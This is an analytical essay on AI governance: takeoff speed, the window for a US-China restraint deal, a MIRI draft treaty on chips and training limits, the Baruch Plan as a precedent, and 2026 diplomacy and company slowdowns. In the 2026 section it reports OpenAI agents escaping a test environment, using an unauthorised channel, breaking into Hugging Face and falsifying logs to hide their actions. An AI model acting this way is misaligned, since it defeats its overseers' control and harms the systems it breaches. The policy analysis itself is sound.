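A leader that is unsure about takeoff speed should probably save its lead for a fast takeoff. Using a six-month lead to slow down would quadruple the length of a two-month takeoff but add only a tenth to a five-year one, so the leader would lose little by saving it if progress proved slow. But the lead has to survive until then, so there is a strong reason to protect models from theft and distillation straight away. Rideout's defences are also worth starting early, because they take time to build and would be useful at either speed. The leader can put off the slowdown, but if takeoff might last only two months, it has to decide beforehand who can order one and on what evidence.

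## Will there be a window for negotiation before AGI?

A leader could also use its lead to bargain with rivals for mutual restraint, but only during a window for negotiation. The window opens when leaders on both sides find the danger credible enough to give something up. It closes when a deal can no longer take effect before somebody gains a decisive lead or loses control of their AI. That closing date comes well before the disaster itself, because diplomats have to agree on terms and inspectors have to get monitoring working:

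window = time until it is too late − time to recognise the danger − time to negotiate − time to build monitoring

If the answer is negative, leaders become convinced only after the last date on which talks could have succeeded.

### An illustrative calendar

Arms control talks have taken anywhere from days to years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START I in 1991. The two countries took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, to agree on their first limits on strategic weapons. The final talks on the 1963 test ban lasted ten days, but they followed almost five years of earlier talks.

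Monitoring takes time too. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, think governments could find every cluster of more than 100 advanced AI chips within 100 days but would need two years to find the smallest clusters that matter.

The calendar below uses invented dates to compare a quick deal (a year of talks and three months to set up monitoring) with a slow one (three years of talks and two years to set up monitoring). It assumes that leaders become convinced one year before AGI, and that a deal is too late once takeoff is over.

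| | AGI in January 2030, six-month takeoff | AGI in January 2030, five-year takeoff | AGI in January 2036, six-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders become convinced | January 2029 | January 2029 | January 2035 |
| Too late | July 2030 | January 2035 | July 2036 |
| Last date to begin talks on a quick deal | April 2029 | October 2033 | April 2035 |
| Window for a quick deal | 3 months | 57 months | 3 months |
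| Last date to begin talks on a slow deal | July 2025 | January 2030 | July 2031 |
| Window for a slow deal | None | 12 months | None |

With a longer timeline, the window here opens and closes six years later but does not get longer, because leaders are waiting for the technology to convince them. A slower takeoff makes the window much longer. If takeoff lasted only a month, even the quick deal would come two months too late.

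A long timeline helps if governments use the time. Arguments might persuade leaders before the technology does, and having monitoring ready beforehand would double the negotiating window from three months to six. Governments could also reach a crude agreement first and settle the details later, which is how Plan A begins. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

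### The breakout objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a stable deal is very unlikely. In a passage from *Situational Awareness* that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argues that leaders who take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much they could gain from it, and will realise that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Each side will be tempted to break out of any agreement and will expect the other to do the same. He points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks deal with a much easier problem.

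Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If one country breaks the agreement and succeeds in building one, its rival has nothing left to retaliate with, so the threat of retaliation cannot enforce the agreement.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that leaders who think the danger outweighs the prize are in a coordination game. The hard part is then assuring each side that the other has stopped.

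That reply works only if inspectors can detect a breakout and governments can respond before it succeeds. Inspectors who needed three months to confirm a violation would be too late in the two-month takeoff that the AI Futures Project expects without a treaty. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest against a deal made late, when both countries already have AI that can do most AI research. He limits it to a tight race and the early phase around superintelligence. An agreement that stopped both countries well short of that point would leave a country that cheated with much more work to do.

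The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to sign a treaty in order to cheat. It argues that American courts would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members ignored them. It compares this to Germany's behaviour under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

This is a good argument against letting each government police itself, but a weaker one against putting foreign inspectors in data centres. The National Institute for Public Policy also says that China wants limits because it is behind, which would give China an honest reason to accept them. The Versailles example shows the danger of weak enforcement as much as the danger of secrecy. Germany hid some of its rearmament in the 1920s, but Hitler announced it in 1935 and the Allies still did not stop him.

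### What could convince leaders in time?

The calendar's most doubtful assumption is that leaders will have a year's warning. Before takeoff, AI may seem useful and mostly under control. The strongest evidence of danger might come from systems that can deceive their developers or improve themselves, and in a fast takeoff those systems might appear only months before superintelligence. Even then the evidence could be ambiguous, as it is for the committee in *AI 2027*. Leaders would have to learn what was happening, believe it and reach an agreement while each month of lead was worth most.

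But there may be a slow stage before the fast one. METR could already measure an acceleration at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when people were still doing much of the research. Governments that watched for this kind of evidence could start talking before AI took over the rest of the research. IAPS expects China to become much more aware of the stakes in the coming years as AI becomes more capable.

An accident might convince leaders faster than a measurement would. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued about nuclear testing for years before the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed the test ban within ten months of it. An AI accident could have a similar effect if it frightened both governments and they traced it to a danger they shared. If it looked like one company's carelessness, they might only tighten the rules for that company.

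Alarm can also start a race, as when China's government pushed Chinese companies to match Claude Mythos Preview. A demonstration that AI can do great damage on its owner's behalf may not help negotiators, because it makes winning the race look more valuable. Evidence that the owner can't control the AI clearly helps them, since it makes winning less attractive.

### Could inspectors check a deal without learning too much?

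Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s, which gives governments a narrow but useful period to prepare. But they doubt that governments could accept the necessary inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are part of everything a modern state does.

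Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because an inspector who examines AI algorithms and training data might learn both military and commercial secrets. By comparison, inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the host country's army.

They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by giving it separate hardware or digital watermarks. They cite rockets as a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers were deployed in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s military planners had put missiles in underground silos, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground. Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing business. The American chemical industry, for example,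 faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was left out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

This could help governments limit AI weapons, but it would do little to stop superintelligence, which a civilian company could build in an ordinary commercial data centre. The proposal also assumes a fairly slow takeoff. Vaynman and Volpe write that an agreement is possible only if nobody can keep a large advantage secret for long and being first to AGI does not let a country eliminate its adversaries. If either condition fails, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for anyone to sign.

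Scher and colleagues propose mainly counting chips and the calculations they perform. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000.

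The AI supply chain is a much better basis for an agreement than for export controls. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks useful choke points, citing the success of China's DeepSeek despite American export controls. But the Chinese government opposed those controls. Under a treaty, it would be helping to find the chips, or at least pretending to, with foreign inspectors watching.

Counting chips does not solve the secrecy problem. The draft treaty allows some medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would see all the code and data for them. It proposes supervised access and bars inspectors from taking data away. It also suggests lighter checks at sensitive military sites, although Scher and colleagues concede that countries might see unequal checks as unfair. A near-total ban would require less intrusive checks, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips were switched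 off or running old models.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to develop it safely. They say this could take decades. Their draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto over its technical body, and limits training and chips to prevent a breakout.

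It would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is below what some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

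The timetable is very fast by the standards of arms control:

| Time after the treaty takes effect | What governments would have done |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Begun monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s |
| Day 10 | Found those of more than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Found those of more than 100 |
| Day 120 | Declared and consolidated every cluster of more than 16, according to the treaty text |
| Year 2 | Finished finding clusters of 16 to 100, according to the appendix |

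The last two rows conflict, and two years seems more realistic. Even the first row assumes that governments already know where the large data centres are and have trained inspectors ready to enter them. In the calendar above, this preparation would have to happen before leaders were convinced, or it would use up part of the window.

Better technology could reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring, secure enough to resist a state that feared being caught, would take two to five years to develop. Adding such monitoring to existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

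A country could leave the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its AI chips during that year. A country planning a breakout would be very unlikely to give notice, so the draft also permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To get more warning of a breakout, governments could destroy the existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding. The draft keeps the chips because they are useful for running existing AI.

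In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with a joint declaration and exchanges of information, but give no dates. Governments have usually approached arms control this way, and a very short timeline might not leave enough time for it.

### Why waiting may close the window

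The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a dangerous training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 140 in six. Intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 11,000, might struggle to find one of 1,200 and could easily miss one of 140.

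The treaty's limit of 16 chips would weaken in the same way. A training run that takes 16 chips two years with today's algorithms would take them about eight months after one year of progress and less than three months after two. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, although governments would find this ban much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

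The window could also narrow as chips spread. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. They think large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what superintelligence could mean. The realisation that makes governments willing to negotiate could therefore also lead them to build secret data centres, which would start to close the window.

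A deal also becomes harder to verify once AI can do AI research. If a model is already dangerous, stopping new training is no longer enough, because inspectors must also know what people are using the model for. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty assumed that existing AI could not speed up research much. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that assumption doubtful, so a treaty signed now might need stricter monitoring than the draft proposed.

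The earliest possible deal is not necessarily the best one, because governments learn more about monitoring each year, and a badly designed treaty could collapse and make a second attempt harder. But governments can build monitoring tools and register chips without first agreeing to stop AI development. This would leave them more options than waiting for proof of danger.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear weapons under international control while it was still the only country that had them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces a series of proposals for such control back to the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944, a year before the first nuclear test.

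The most important early plan for international control of nuclear weapons was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) explains that the report found ordinary inspections inadequate. The report proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and thorium, starting at the mine. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

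President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). He also wanted to punish violators without allowing any country to use its Security Council veto to protect them.

The two sides could not agree on who would go first, and each proposed a plan that put the larger risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons, in return for what Signore Galilei calls a "pinky promise" of later disarmament. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control.

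Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945 and had spies in the American programme, so he had good reason to think he could get a bomb without a deal. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

More than three years passed between Baruch's speech and that test, much longer than the quick deal in the calendar would need. Leaders on both sides knew what the bomb could do. A window for negotiation can therefore be long enough and still produce no agreement if neither side trusts the other to keep a promise later. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". A government risks little by backing a plan that it expects its rival to refuse.

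An AI agreement would have some advantages over the Baruch Plan. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so both countries could stop at the same time and neither would have to disarm first. The United States would still give up a lead, but not a working weapon. The risk of losing control of AI could also give both countries a reason to stop that was missing in 1946, since nuclear weapons do not act on their own.

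Satellites would help too, as they did with the arms limits of the 1970s. They can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating.

In other respects AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were. By 1946 the bomb had destroyed two cities and nobody doubted that it worked, whereas leaders may have to give up superintelligence based on a forecast. A country that broke the Baruch Plan would have needed months or years to build reactors and factories, but an AI breakout might take weeks. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that the political setting is also worse, because an American-led system grew up around nuclear weapons, while AI is arriving in a more disordered world.

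Governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but they reached weaker agreements later. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the first limits on strategic weapons followed in 1972. Governments had those later chances because the Soviet bomb did not settle the contest. If IAPS is right that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, they might have later chances with AI too, since the losing side would still have bargaining power. They would have no such chance if the first superintelligence escaped human control.

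## Did the events of 2026 open a window for restraint?

The events of 2026 made the dangers of AI visible and the American and Chinese governments more willing to discuss them, but neither government has so far agreed to slow development. By early December they had promised to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their leaders had reportedly agreed that people should take part in major military decisions. Some American companies had also delayed part of their work.

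### Talks before there was much to fear

In November 2023, President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating a hotline for AI emergencies. The two governments followed up with talks in Geneva in May 2024.

About nine officials from each country met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that the director of the US AI Safety Institute led a long presentation on testing and monitoring AI, while China sent the diplomat in charge of North American affairs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the Americans were trying to manage AI risks and the Chinese their relationship with the United States. The US government also announced new tariffs that day, including a quadrupled rate on Chinese electric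 cars.

Accounts of the talks differ. Soon afterwards, two Biden officials called them cordial and said they had prepared the way for further talks. Two years later, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

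Americans have similar suspicions. Washington came to regret earlier deals with Beijing, including the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization. In AI talks, China could again argue that it is behind and ask for concessions.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No AI accident prompted the agreement, which was easy to reach because neither country wanted a computer to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up any advantage in AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he recalls they showed little interest.

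### From Mythos to an incident channel

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had caused alarm in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. They said this alarm had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. These accounts could both be true, since governments give up much less by agreeing to a hotline than by agreeing to limits on AI.

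Mythos mainly showed what AI could do for its owner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that Mythos had proved AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The Chinese government responded to Mythos by pushing Chinese companies to match it.

The summer's break-ins were evidence that developers could lose control of their own systems. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites METR's investigation for these numbers. The broadcaster VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

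The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less serious incidents. As the head of a competitor, he had a reason to emphasize OpenAI's failure, but his admission makes it less likely that the warning was an attack on OpenAI.

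In September American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then spent three days in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), they also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

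A working channel would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to handle the warnings.

For example, suppose an American company's agents escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack, and a warning within hours could stop them from retaliating. But the warning would also reveal what the agents could do and how the company lost control of them, so an American official might prefer to say nothing. This is why Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they share through it.

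By early December it was unclear whether the channel or the dialogue had begun. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have met again on the subject at November's Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit.

The order of events suggests that the incidents helped produce the September agreement, but doesn't prove it. The idea of an emergency channel goes back to Woodside, and both leaders also wanted calm for the sake of trade.

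### Human control and new chip limits in the same week

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit, their third meeting of the year.

Bessent described the result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers much more than nuclear weapons, so it would be a real advance on the 2024 accord.

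But the evidence for it is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not any limits on military systems. American officials haven't explained what counts as human involvement, which could mean one officer approving a whole operation or someone confirming every strike.

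TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be difficult even with inspectors, who could confirm that an officer sits in the command centre but not that the officer ever overrules the machine.

Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but doesn't report what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

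Both governments continued to reject a slowdown. At the summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and that its companies' progress was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and the military understanding, which in his view had "nothing to do with competition".

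EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety. He did not propose going slower, and China's foreign ministry had already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards.

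Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are close to the self-improving AI that worries Amodei, and they may be the most promising subject for a narrow agreement on development itself. But Gao is an adviser, and Beijing has not adopted his proposal.

### How much did the companies slow down?

Some American companies have gone further than their government. In his September essay, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and thought that "even an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally as much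 coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the company's account, in which the pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also dropped plans to release a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model, which had done worse in safety tests.

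Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also imposed a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these steps as a start on rules he wants Congress to adopt. Under those rules, the waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

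To estimate the most that such a wait could slow progress, suppose a company produces a new frontier model every four months and research stops completely during the wait. Anthropic's current rule of 14 days would then make each cycle 12% longer, so a year's progress would take about 13 months. The proposed law's 60 to 90 days would make each cycle about 50% to 75% longer, so a year's progress would take 18 to 21 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would carry on working. A company would need about nine postponements like the one Anthropic has announced to gain a full year.

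Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The quotation and figures appear in a hostile article, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the figures are right, slowing down by an extra year or two would use up the whole American lead unless China also slowed down or fell behind for lack of chips.

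This is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China, even though the controls increase Chinese suspicion of American warnings. He also rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Companies kept releasing new models during the slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's behaviour matters most because a company that slows down alone mainly loses its place to a competitor that doesn't.

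OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, therefore proposed in November that companies agree on a shared limit on how capable their models can be until they can monitor them better.

The ceiling is hard to measure. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But each company measures perplexity on different data, and the score doesn't reflect gains from later training. A company could officially stay under the ceiling while its models kept improving. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

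The White House has concentrated on oversight. In September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, and on 3 December they set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Date | What the companies plan to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
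| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for keeping models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convened an independent board committee to review compliance |

The second item addresses the kind of break-in that happened in July. Outside auditors could also give each company more confidence that the others were being careful. But none of the steps limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one.

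### A first step or the limit?

Optimists think Washington and Beijing need practice before they can negotiate anything difficult. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

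The armed forces are already getting some of this practice. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and held talks in Shanghai later that month on avoiding dangerous encounters between their forces. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said in December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China, as reported in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

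The Cold War offers some support for this view, but also shows how long the process can take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the first limits on strategic weapons nine years later. At that pace, a channel agreed in 2026 would lead to limits on AI in 2035. This could be soon enough if AGI arrives in the late 2030s, but not if it arrives in 2028.

Opinion within the industry has moved much faster. Alexandr Wang, who declared in a 2025 advertisement that America had to win the AI war, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

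Democrats take control of Congress in January, which could make domestic limits more likely but a deal with China harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Pessimists think the governments may already have gone about as far as they can. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said this about the September summit. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about summits, because the United States had not changed its basic decision to compete.

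The pessimists better explain the lack of any limit on pace. The summer's incidents did not frighten both governments in the same way. OpenAI's agents did most of their known damage outside China, so officials could treat the break-ins as one company's failure and ask for better controls. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks, which makes the danger a reason for American companies to go faster. A more serious accident that hurt both countries would better test whether danger can lead them to accept limits. The columnist Thomas Friedman expects a "perfect AI storm" to force them into talks on regulation around 2027, according to Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, but waiting for such an accident would be a reckless way to seek restraint.

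Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have to settle import duties and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January, so AI may get little of their time. They could still set a date for the dialogue, agree on which incidents to report and put the military understanding in writing. These steps would not slow AI development, but keeping small promises would give each government some evidence that the other might keep a larger one.
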